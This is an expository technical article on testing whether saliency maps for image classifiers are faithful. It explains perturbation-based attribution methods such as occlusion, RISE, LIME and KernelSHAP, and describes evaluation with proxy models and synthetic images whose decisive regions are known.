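# Do saliency maps show what a model uses? Testing attribution methods with proxy models and synthetic data

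## What would it mean for a saliency map to be faithful?

A saliency map is an array of numbers that gives each pixel of an image, or each feature of some other input, a score for its importance to one output of a machine learning model. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the picture. Researchers use such maps to find out why a neural network gave the answer it gave, and in particular to catch networks that reach right answers for bad reasons. (Vision scientists also use the term for maps of where human eyes settle first, which is a separate subject.)

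Most of these models are image classifiers. They take the pixel values of a picture and compute a number, called the class score, for each category they have learned, such as "baseball bat" or "tennis racket". The classifier's answer is the category with the highest score. A person can inspect every parameter that went into a score and still not know which part of the picture the score depended on.

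An attribution method computes a saliency map from a model and an input. Perturbation-based methods change parts of the input and record how the output changes. Gradient-based methods use the model's derivatives or pass scores backwards through its layers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed an early gradient-based method, which takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and marks the pixels where it is large. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a small change to these pixels would change the prediction most. The method needs only one backward pass through the network. Perturbation-based methods are slow because they run the model many times, but *XRAI* (2019), a paper on attribution by image regions, acknowledges that they directly estimate the effect of a part of the input.

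Different methods often return different maps for the same network and picture. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe this "disagreement problem" as a basic obstacle to trusting any of them. Choosing between two maps first requires defining what makes a map good.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing models, distinguishes two properties of explanations that many earlier papers had conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful saliency map therefore marks the features the model used, whether or not they look sensible, while a plausible one marks the features a person would expect to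 matter.

A saliency map can easily be faithful or convincing without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether a saliency map is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testing whether people make better decisions with the explanations does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it was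 right and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights had anything to do with how the model works.

Faithfulness needs a measure that does not depend on human approval, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and each indirect measure rests on its own assumptions.

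### The baseball bat

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that has learned to detect baseball bats in photographs. Bats often appear with a hitter and a glove, so a network that detects those instead may be right nearly as often. If the network does this, a map that marks the bat is wrong, though it looks right because people expect the network to rely on the bat. A faithful map would mark the hitter and the glove but not the bat, and most viewers would think the method had failed.

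Many evaluations still score maps against what people expect. Annotators draw a box around the object, and the evaluator measures how well the map overlaps with it. Kim and colleagues call this one of the predominant kinds of test. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 papers that propose ways of evaluating explanations. Consistent with this description, 119 of the papers compare explanations with a correct answer attached to the dataset, and in 69 of those the answer comes from human annotation.

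To see what such a score measures, suppose for simplicity that the network uses either the bat or the objects that appear with it, and that the map marks one or the other.

| The network uses | The map marks | Overlap with a box around the bat | Is the map faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bat | the bat | high | yes |
| the bat | the hitter and glove | low | no |
| the hitter and glove | the bat | high | no |
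| the hitter and glove | the hitter and glove | low | yes |

A low score means that either the network or the map is at fault, but doesn't show which. A high score is arguably worse for the evaluator, because a bad map of a bad network gets the same score as a good map of a good one. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the same four combinations of good or bad maps and networks, and conclude that someone who judges a map by its appearance reaches the right verdict in only one of them.

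A highly accurate network can still rely on the wrong thing, so high accuracy doesn't rule out the bottom half of the table. Kim and colleagues point out that datasets often contain spurious correlations, such as the one between bats and gloves, which hold in the collected pictures but aren't part of what the label means. A network can score well on test pictures by exploiting them. Assuming otherwise would also ignore one of the main reasons for wanting saliency maps, which is to catch a network that relies on the glove. A method scores lower on the box test when it correctly reveals this.

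### Two kinds of correct answer

The annotators' box correctly marks the bat, which is what makes the label "bat" true of the photograph. But the model may use other parts of the photograph to predict that label.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explicitly distinguish two kinds of "ground truth", or correct answer. The first is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. The second is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on correlations that nobody wanted it to learn. Faithfulness is agreement with the features that the model uses.

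Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use a small example to show how much the two answers can differ. They trained a linear model on the records of 25,535 people in a health survey to predict death within five years. The model received each person's age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the amount that player adds to a team's result, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the result.

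To apply the rule, one has to decide what the model's output is while some features are still missing. One option is to fill them in without regard to the known ones. For a linear model the credit of feature $i$ then comes to

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

its coefficient times its distance from the average. Body mass index has no coefficient in this model, so it gets nothing. The other option is to fill in the missing features with what one would expect given the known ones. Somebody's body mass index is a good clue to their waist measurement, so learning it shifts the expected output, and it receives credit for the prediction of a model that never had access to it.

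Neither figure is a miscalculation. Chen and colleagues call the first way "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and argue that the choice depends on the purpose. An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responded to. In an experiment on real loan records, the researchers reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking was true to the model. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response has no interest in one particular fitted model. For that case they simulated a response from 40 genes out of 1,000, and the ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40. (Both rankings are of the perturbation-based kind, since both depend on how the output changes as features go missing, and the inputs were tables of numbers, not images.)

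*ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a system that estimates feature importance from only the data and a model's predictions, without access to the model itself. The paper acknowledges that the results can only be true to the data. They may be useful, but they cannot establish what a network uses.

The distinction matters as soon as experimenters start making their own pictures. The dataset in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) consists of noisy versions of circles, rectangles and other basic shapes, each with a built-in correct heatmap that matches human intuition. This fixes the features that determine the label. A network trained on those pictures may use all of them, or some, or something else. (Researchers also dispute whether "what the model used" always has a single answer.)

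### Testing on a model with a known answer

Nobody has a list of the features that an ordinary trained network used, so researchers often test a saliency map by deleting the pixels it marks and checking whether the class score falls. Dembinsky and colleagues count 75 papers that use some version of this test. But the network was probably not trained on photographs with a grey hole where an object should be. Such a picture is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the network may respond to it erratically. The score may drop because the object is gone or because the hole is unusual. Perturbation-based methods run the same risk because they also alter the image to compute their maps. This makes the deletion test partly circular for them, since a method and a test that make the same kind of hole can agree because they share the same error.

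The alternative is to replace the model of interest with a proxy model, which researchers train or build so that they know, or can check, which features it uses. The test then has four steps.

1. Choose a model whose used features are known. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set the weights of a network by hand. Kim and colleagues instead trained networks on synthetic data, generated inputs whose contents, labels and informative parts the experimenter sets, and then checked what the networks had learned.
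2. Run the attribution method on this model and an input, just as one would on a real network.
3. Compare the resulting map with the known region, the part of the input that the test takes as the correct answer.
4. Infer something about the method.

Researchers have no common name for proxy models. Zhang and colleagues describe designed networks in a "controllable environment". Dembinsky and colleagues use "White Box Model Check" for tests on models with readable logic, such as decision trees and small networks with hand-set weights. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use "SAIG" (Synthetic Artificial Intelligence Ground Truth) for the whole approach of testing on artificial data. "Proxy" can also mean any indirect measure of faithfulness.

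The terms "surrogate" and "proxy model" are easily confused. LIME, a perturbation-based method, queries a model on altered copies of one input, fits a simple model such as a linear regression to the outputs, and takes its importance scores from that simple model, which is called the surrogate. The surrogate imitates the model under study and is part of the attribution method, whereas a proxy model takes the place of the model under study. A researcher can therefore run LIME on a proxy model, in which case LIME fits a surrogate to the proxy.

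The inference in the last step is lopsided, and Zhang and colleagues put the reason in symbols. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models for which somebody recommends an attribution method $\mathcal{A}$, say convolutional image classifiers. Let $D$ be a dataset and $M$ a measure of how well the maps match the features that a model uses. The method is faithful across the class, at level $\gamma$, if

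$$M(\mathcal{A}(f, D), f, D) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

A single model that falls below $\gamma$ refutes this claim, but proving it would require checking every model in the class, which nobody can do. Failure on a proxy model is therefore evidence against the method as a general tool, because people offer it for any model of that type. Success shows only that the method works on that proxy model.

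The argument from failure holds only if the proxy model belongs to $\mathcal{F}$. A defender of the method can say that training would never produce a network with the proxy's hand-set weights, so the method's failure on that network does not refute a claim about trained networks. Zhang and colleagues say the main challenge is designing a model that counts as a member of the class, so they use conventional layers and a conventional size.

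Jacovi and Goldberg make the opposite complaint, that methods are too easy to refute. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so loses part of it, which means that every method will go wrong on some input. Researchers could keep publishing counterexamples indefinitely without helping anyone choose a method. Jacovi and Goldberg ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space. This seems right, and proxy models can measure these degrees reasonably well. An evaluator can choose both $\gamma$ and $\mathcal{F}$, and it is more useful to know how far a method fell short, and on what sort of model, than to know only that it failed.

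Kim and colleagues suggest that a method's score on their simple tasks is roughly an optimistic upper bound on its performance in messier, real settings. This does not follow from logic alone, because it assumes that attribution methods do no better on complicated models and cluttered photographs than on simple ones. That assumption is plausible, and their own results, which concern gradient-based methods, suggest it holds. But it is an empirical claim, and perturbation-based methods need separate evidence. Even if the assumption is true, a method with an excellent score on a proxy model could score anywhere below that on a real network.

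## How do perturbation-based methods produce a saliency map?

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits many perturbation-based methods into one framework. It sorts them partly by what they replace hidden parts of the input with and partly by how they summarise the effect of hiding them. The best-known methods for images also differ in which parts they hide together.

The hiding itself works in much the same way everywhere. Let $x$ be the image, $f(x)$ its class score and $r$ a replacement image, such as plain black or a blurred copy of $x$. A mask $m$ holds a number for every pixel, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "replace". As Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) write it in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, the model then receives

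$$x_m = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot r,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

A trivial model makes it easier to see what each method does with the scores. Suppose that $f$ outputs 1 if pixel $c$ is visible and 0 if the mask hides it, regardless of the other pixels. A faithful map of this model would mark only $c$.

### Sliding a patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square over each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

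This method is called occlusion. For each patch $P$ it computes the drop

$$d_P = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } P \text{ replaced}).$$

Neighbouring patches overlap, so each pixel's score combines the drops from all the patches that cover it, commonly by averaging them.

Take a single row of pixels and a patch three pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time. Three patches cover $c$, and each of them causes a drop of 1. Every other patch causes none. The pixel next to $c$ also lies under three patches, but only two of these hide $c$, so it scores 2/3. The next one along shares one patch with $c$ and scores 1/3. Around the decisive pixel the map therefore reads

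$$\tfrac13,\quad \tfrac23,\quad 1,\quad \tfrac23,\quad \tfrac13.$$

The peak is in the right place, but four pixels that the model ignores receive credit. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves more generally that patch occlusion can credit a pixel with effects that do not involve it. Other ways of combining the drops don't help much. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds each relative drop to the pixels that the mask hid, then divides by the total. In this example, that gives 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9, 1/9. Recording each drop only at the centre of its patch gives three 1s in a row.

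A patch of width $w$ spreads one pixel's effect over $2w-1$ pixels. A patch of width 1 would avoid this spread for this model, but hiding one pixel of a real photograph barely changes the score.

Occlusion also has a weakness that changing the patch size doesn't fix. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts these methods into one notation, points out that occlusion measures only what a patch adds to an otherwise complete image, not what it adds when other patches are hidden too. If the model needs only one of two distant pixels, hiding either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so both get zero.

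### Random masks

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides many parts at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of pixel $i$ as the average class score over all random masks $M$ that leave the pixel visible:

$$S(i) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_M) \mid M(i) = 1\right] \approx \frac{1}{N p}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x_{M_n})\, M_n(i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks and $p$ is the average share of the image that a mask keeps. The procedure for images of 224 by 224 pixels is as follows.

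1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 with probability $p = 0.5$, otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, interpolating between cells so that their edges are soft.
3. Crop it at a random offset, so that the borders between cells fall in different places each time.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, run the model, and multiply the mask by the probability of the class.
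5. Repeat this 4,000 or 8,000 times, depending on the network, add up the weighted masks and divide by $Np$.

The cells are about 32 pixels wide. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently because small scattered changes can sharply change a network's score and the number of possible masks would be enormous.

For the trivial model, we can safely mask pixels independently, which simplifies the arithmetic. The model outputs 1 whenever $c$ is visible, so $S(c) = 1$. Of the masks that keep some other pixel, half also keep $c$. The model outputs 1 for that half and 0 for the rest, so every pixel except $c$ scores 0.5.

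The constant 0.5 comes from the definition, not from a sampling error. The definition measures how high the score is when a pixel is visible, rather than how much higher it is than usual. If a share $p$ of the pixels were kept, the background would be $p$. This offset doesn't affect the ranking of the pixels, and rescaling the map so that its lowest value is 0 removes it, but a test that uses the raw values will include it.

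Sampling the masks adds noise. The scores of the irrelevant pixels would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.09 with 100 masks and by about 0.01 with 8,000. The real procedure would also blur this map, since pixels in the same cell as $c$ are nearly always visible when $c$ is.

### Fitting a linear model: LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It hides random sets of superpixels and fits a linear surrogate model that predicts the class score from the presence or absence of each one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Garreau and Mardaoui analysed its default version for images in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021).

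That version makes 1,000 altered copies of the image. For each copy $i$ it tosses a coin for every superpixel $j$ and records $z_{ij} = 1$ if the superpixel stays. If not, LIME fills the superpixel with its own mean colour. It then chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i} \pi_i \Big( f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 .$$

The last term discourages large coefficients and has little effect with this many copies. The weight $\pi_i$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, which is what "local" refers to. But the coin tosses remove about half the superpixels from nearly every copy, and a copy with half missing still gets a weight of about 0.5, so LIME's neighbourhood of an image consists largely of images with about half their content removed.

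Each $\beta_j$ is the score of a whole superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what these scores converge to as the number of copies grows. If the weights are all nearly equal,

$$\beta_j = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[f(x_z) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_z)]\right).$$

The first expectation is the RISE score of superpixel $j$, and LIME removes the offset by subtracting the overall average. If each pixel were its own superpixel, the trivial model's decisive pixel $c$ would get $2(1 - 0.5) = 1$ and the others $2(0.5 - 0.5) = 0$, which is the faithful map. With ordinary superpixels, every pixel in the superpixel that contains $c$ gets a score of 1. The map then shows a sharp-edged patch instead of a fading blur, and the patch's outline depends on the segmentation, not on the model.

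Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a detector that outputs 1 only if all the pixels of some shape are lit. When the shape spans $p$ superpixels, each receives a score of about $1/2^{p-1}$, and experiments on a handwritten digit matched this prediction. If a boundary cuts off even a tiny corner of the shape, the score of the superpixel that holds the rest is halved. With four superpixels, each gets 1/8, so their scores add up to only half of the model's output.

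Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, changed the weights so that the regression yields Shapley values. Their method is KernelSHAP. With $M$ superpixels, a copy that keeps $k$ of them gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\, k\,(M-k)},$$

and the penalty on large coefficients disappears. For four superpixels the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for copies that keep one, two and three. The copies that say most about a single superpixel, because it is the only one present or the only one missing, count most. At $k = 0$ and $k = M$ the weight is infinite, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the original image's score and that of the fully replaced one.

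KernelSHAP agrees with LIME on the trivial model, because adding $c$ raises the output by 1 whatever else is present. For a shape with four pieces, the output rises only when the last piece is added. Each piece is equally likely to be last in a random order, so KernelSHAP gives each 1/4, while LIME gives each 1/8. The scores differ because the methods define importance differently, and both are accurate about the detector.

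Both are limited by the image regions they perturb. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels can't explain such a model, because the sepia tone covers the whole photograph.

### Searching for the best mask

The methods so far try a set of masks fixed in advance or drawn at random. Mask optimisation searches for a single mask that does the job best. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, describe an earlier version that solves

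$$\max_m \; f(x_m) - \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - \beta\, R(m).$$

The first term rewards a high class score, the second a small visible region, and the third a smooth outline. The third term is needed because an unrestricted search finds odd, scattered patterns that fool the network. Fong and colleagues object that the terms have no common unit, so different values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ give different masks, with no way to tell which is right.

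Their replacement, the extremal perturbation, fixes the visible area at a share $a$ of the image, allows only sufficiently smooth masks, and maximises the score alone:

$$m_a = \underset{m \text{ smooth},\; \text{area}(m) = a}{\arg\max} \; f(x_m).$$

They repeated this search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the image and took the smallest area whose score reached that of the untouched image. Each search ran for 1,600 steps and blurred the parts of the image that weren't kept. In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping only the best 15 percent or so scored higher than keeping everything.

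The search follows the derivative of the score with respect to the mask, so unlike occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP, it needs access to the model's internals. It is still a perturbation-based method because it measures the effect of hiding pixels.

This search would have no gradient to follow on the trivial model as it stands, because the output jumps from 0 to 1. If the jump were smoothed a little, the search should find $c$. But every mask of the right area that fully reveals $c$ scores the same. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the smallest area that Fong and colleagues used contains about 2,500 pixels. The mask would mark all of them equally strongly, though only one would be $c$, and it might not be near the middle.

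### What the settings change

Papers usually introduce a method as a combination of design choices and compare it with other combinations. Petsiuk and colleagues, for example, compared RISE with a sliding patch of 64 by 64 pixels that moved 8 pixels at a time. On the deletion test, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.108 and the patch 0.142 with the network ResNet-50. They tried only that patch size, which is large. If one averages the drops in the model's score, a single decisive pixel gives credit to a square 120 pixels across, more than a quarter of the image. The comparison therefore can't show how much of RISE's advantage comes from its random masks and how much from the size of the patch.

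Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations*, independently varied the segmentation, the way of choosing masks, the number of masks and the formula, and tested the combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. To score a map, they hid the image in ten steps, once starting from the least important pixels and once from the most important, and took the difference between the two average class probabilities. A larger difference means a better map. The table gives these differences in percent, averaged over the other settings, for images divided into 49 segments.

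| Which segments each mask hides | Number of masks | RISE formula | LIME formula | SHAP formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one at a time | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| a random half | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| a random half | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| a random half | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |

Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the formula, which papers tend to advertise, matters least. For RISE and LIME the algebra predicts this. Their LIME weighted all copies equally, so with enough random masks its scores are just the RISE scores shifted and doubled, and the test looks only at the ranking. The collapse at 50 masks has a simple cause too: a linear model of 49 segments has 50 coefficients, and 50 masks leave no data to average out the noise. (The SHAP column is weaker evidence about KernelSHAP, because the formula they give leaves the intercept out of the weighting.)

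Like other deletion tests, this one is partly circular for perturbation-based methods, and it does not compare the maps with a known answer.

The size of the patch or cell affects the saliency map. Large patches blur it, and small ones may hide too little to change the model's output. The oldest evidence on size is mostly visual. In an appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues tried occlusion patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that occlusion maps focused on the main subject only when the patches were bigger. These observations do not establish which size gives the most faithful map.

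In the master's thesis *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) observed that RISE maps converge quickly but are coarse when the grid has fewer than 6 cells per side, and are noisy when it has more than 12, unless more than 10,000 masks are used. A finer grid also helped RISE point to the right object in pictures with several objects of the same kind, but made it less accurate in pictures with only one. These findings are tentative at best, because Sakowicz's main sweep of settings used only two pictures. They are consistent with two examples from Brunke and colleagues, in which finer grids separated individual objects more clearly but made repeated runs agree better in one picture and worse in the other.

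In RISE, the size of the cells also determines how soft their edges are. Sakowicz built a variant with irregular cells and adjustable blur to test the effect of irregular shapes, but found that the blur affected quality far more than the shapes did.

**Number of masks.** More masks reduce the noise, but even a large number may not be enough. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, keeping the 7 by 7 grid and $p = 0.5$. Each run used 32,768 new masks, four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues used for the same type of network. The three maps agreed for only 389 photographs. Brunke and colleagues set the cut-off for agreement at the most common distance between maps and then checked it by eye. A looser cut-off would have raised the count, but a map that changes between runs can't be a dependable account of an unchanged model.

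**Share of pixels kept.** One of the failed cases was a picture of several goldfish. When the masks kept half of the pixels ($p = 0.5$), the maps never converged. With $p = 0.1$ they did, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. Brunke and colleagues suggest that half of the picture nearly always includes at least one fish, so every mask gets a high score. Suppose there are five fish, each filling one cell, and any one is enough for an output of 1. At $p = 0.5$, RISE gives each fish 1 and the background $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$, a difference that noise can easily hide. At $p = 0.1$, the background falls to $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$.

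A low $p$ can work badly when the model needs several parts of the picture together. Masks that keep only a tenth of the picture will rarely show all of those parts, so nearly every score will be close to zero. The right $p$ depends on how the model combines its evidence, which the user is trying to find out.

**Segmentation.** *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls segmentation crucial to LIME's explanations, because LIME can only hide whole superpixels. Pihlgren and Främling compared a regular grid with SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. With the RISE formula and one score per segment, the average was 15.8 for the grid and 18.0 for SLIC. When they instead gave each pixel its own score, based on how strongly the soft-edged masks had faded it, the grid reached 17.8 and SLIC 18.8. Soft edges thus offset much of the harm from badly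 placed boundaries.

**Replacement value.** Hiding a part has an effect only if the replacement differs from what was there. For a model that is linear in the pixels, Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME's score for a superpixel is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in \text{superpixel } j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - r_u),$$

where $\lambda_u$ is the model's coefficient for pixel $u$. If a superpixel is a uniform blue and LIME fills it with its mean colour, nothing changes and it scores zero, however much the model relies on blue there. *LIMEtree* (2020) notes that smaller segments are more likely to be uniform. Someone who refines the segmentation to get a sharper map may therefore stop LIME from hiding anything.

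Brunke and colleagues tested RISE with five replacements for the masked pixels: black, grey, white, the value that becomes zero after the network's preprocessing, and a strong blur. They used 16,384 masks and only photographs on which repeated runs agreed, so noise can't explain the differences. The choice of replacement changed how many people the map highlighted in one picture, and moved the emphasis from a bird's left wing to its feet in another. The published examples are few and were selected to show disagreement, but they do show that neutral-looking replacements aren't always interchangeable. Blur also has to be strong enough, because the network could often still recognise images blurred at the milder settings of some earlier studies.

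All of these replacements can create out-of-distribution inputs. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) mentions a proposal to fill the gap with realistic content from a generative model. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) object that this replaces one feature with another instead of removing it, and that the result may look normal to people but still be unlike the training data. They keep the ordinary masks and multiply each class probability by an estimate of how similar the masked image is to the training data. The estimate is 0 if the image is no more similar than an all-grey picture, and 1 if it is at least as similar as the original. This reduces the influence of confident predictions on unusual images. It probably also favours masks that hide little, since those leave the image closest to the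 original, and so changes the effective share of pixels kept.

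## How are images made whose important region is known in advance?

Patch size, segmentation and replacement value all change a saliency map. To find out which settings make the map more faithful, researchers need images whose important region they already know, so they generate the images themselves in five steps.

1. Choose some objects and some backgrounds.
2. Write a rule that computes a label from certain parts of the picture and ignores the rest.
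3. Randomise whatever the rule ignores, such as the position and size of the objects and what lies behind them.
4. While drawing each picture, save a mask of the pixels that belong to the deciding parts.
5. Train a network on the pictures and labels, and check its accuracy on new pictures.

The mask then serves as the known region. Its accuracy depends heavily on the third step, randomising the background. If every circle stood on a dark background and every square on a light one, a network could predict the label from the background, and a mask of the shapes would mark the wrong region. Randomising makes the background $B$ independent of the label $Y$, so $P(Y \mid B) = P(Y)$ and the background alone does not help predict the label.

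*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen designs for images whose important region is known in advance. Most designs treat each pixel as either important or unimportant. The objects in the images range from plain squares to photographs. Several designs arrange photographs of different classes in a mosaic, and the important region is the set of tiles that show the class in question.

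Studies with these designs have tested perturbation-based methods less often than the popular gradient-based ones. LIME appears in eight of the sixteen studies, some form of SHAP in seven, and RISE and occlusion in four each. The gradient-based methods Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM appear in eleven each.

### Which pixels should count?

Tjoa and Guan, in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, drew ten classes of artificial "cells". Three classes are round cells, one plain, one with a bar across it and one with a plus sign. Three are rectangles that differ only in the main colour of their borders. Three are round cells with one, three or eight tails, and the last class has no cell at all. Their program places each cell on one of three types of background and saves a heatmap. Pixels that distinguish the class from the others, such as the bar or the coloured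 border, get 0.9, the rest of the cell gets 0.4 and the background gets 0. The heatmap thus shows both where the object is and which parts of it determine its class, whereas a simple outline would not distinguish the two.

Tjoa and Guan trained three types of network to at least 95 percent accuracy and tested eight gradient-based methods. Most of the maps missed much of the marked area, and many highlighted only the edges of a cell.

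This is a failure only if the networks used the body. A network needs only a few pixels of border to tell the three rectangles apart. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that their heatmaps rest on human judgement and that there may be more than one way to draw them. The class without a cell is especially awkward because its label depends on something that is missing. The correct heatmap is therefore blank, but the methods generally returned a lattice of spots.

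A different design gives each type of object a weight. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, compute the label of a picture $I$ from a function that they set in advance:

$$F(I) = \sum_i w_i\, g(p_i, I).$$

Here $g(p_i, I)$ is the number of objects of type $p_i$ in the picture and $w_i$ is the weight of that type. Each picture in the AIXI-Shape dataset is 128 by 128 pixels and contains at most two circles, two squares and two crosses, none of which overlap. One version of the function gives the three types weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The network learns to predict $F$, and the known answer assigns each object's weight to its pixels. Unlike a binary mask, this answer can reveal when a map marks the right objects in the wrong proportions.

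The weights don't always describe what decides the label, however. For their classification task, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues set the label to 1 if

$$a - \tfrac12 b \ge 0$$

and to 0 otherwise, where $a$ and $b$ count two types of shape. Since no picture has more than two of either, the label is 0 only if there are no shapes of the first type and at least one of the second. Take a picture with a single shape of the first type and none of the second. Its label is 1, and it stays 1 if the shape disappears, but the known answer still gives that shape the larger weight.

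Miró-Nicolau and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared their known answer with LIME, the only attribution method in the study. The two agreed least on pictures where hiding every object left the function's output unchanged. In a case like the single shape, they disagree because the known answer is wrong, not because LIME is.

Elsewhere the agreement was close. They had changed LIME so that it hid whole objects and tried all possible combinations, at most $2^6 = 64$, instead of a random sample. They compared the maps using the earth mover's distance, which treats the scores as piles of earth and measures the work needed to turn one map into the other. A perfect match scores 0, and they give 1 as the worst value. With trained networks, LIME's distance from the known answer was between 0.07 and 0.09.

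### Same objects, different backgrounds

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the background by placing identical artificial lesions on Perlin noise, which is a smooth, cloud-like random texture, and on real MRI slices of human brains. Half of the images had no lesions, and the other half had two round lesions, each 10 pixels across, in the upper half of the brain outline. Networks of the same design learned to tell the two groups apart, with average accuracies of 98 percent on the noise and 94 percent on the scans.

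The methods were again all gradient-based, and which ones did well depended on the background. The plain gradient gave clearer and sparser maps on the brain scans, while guided backpropagation, a variant that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network, did better on the noise. Several methods produced maps that mostly reproduced the background. Some marked lesions in images that had none, mainly on the scans. The lesions were the same in both sets, so the differences must come from the backgrounds or from what each network learned on them. A separate network was trained for each background, so it is impossible to tell which.

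The best evidence on how backgrounds affect perturbation-based methods comes from Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*. They put the shapes from AIXI-Shape on three backgrounds: regular black-and-white stripes, one wood texture used in every picture, and a collection of 5,640 textures. They trained a network on each set, with nearly perfect results, and ran thirteen attribution methods at their default settings. The table gives the average earth mover's distance for six of these methods, where lower is better.

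| Method | Type | Stripes | One wood texture | 5,640 textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | perturbation-based | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.394 |
| KernelSHAP | perturbation-based | 0.442 | 0.310 | 0.281 |
| RISE | perturbation-based | 0.913 | 0.823 | 0.302 |
| SmoothGrad | gradient-based | 0.270 | 0.322 | 0.249 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient-based | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| Guided backpropagation | gradient-based | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.019 |

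The perturbation-based methods did much worse than the best gradient-based ones on every background. One of them, RISE, did far better on the most varied set than on the others, though that set might have been expected to be harder.

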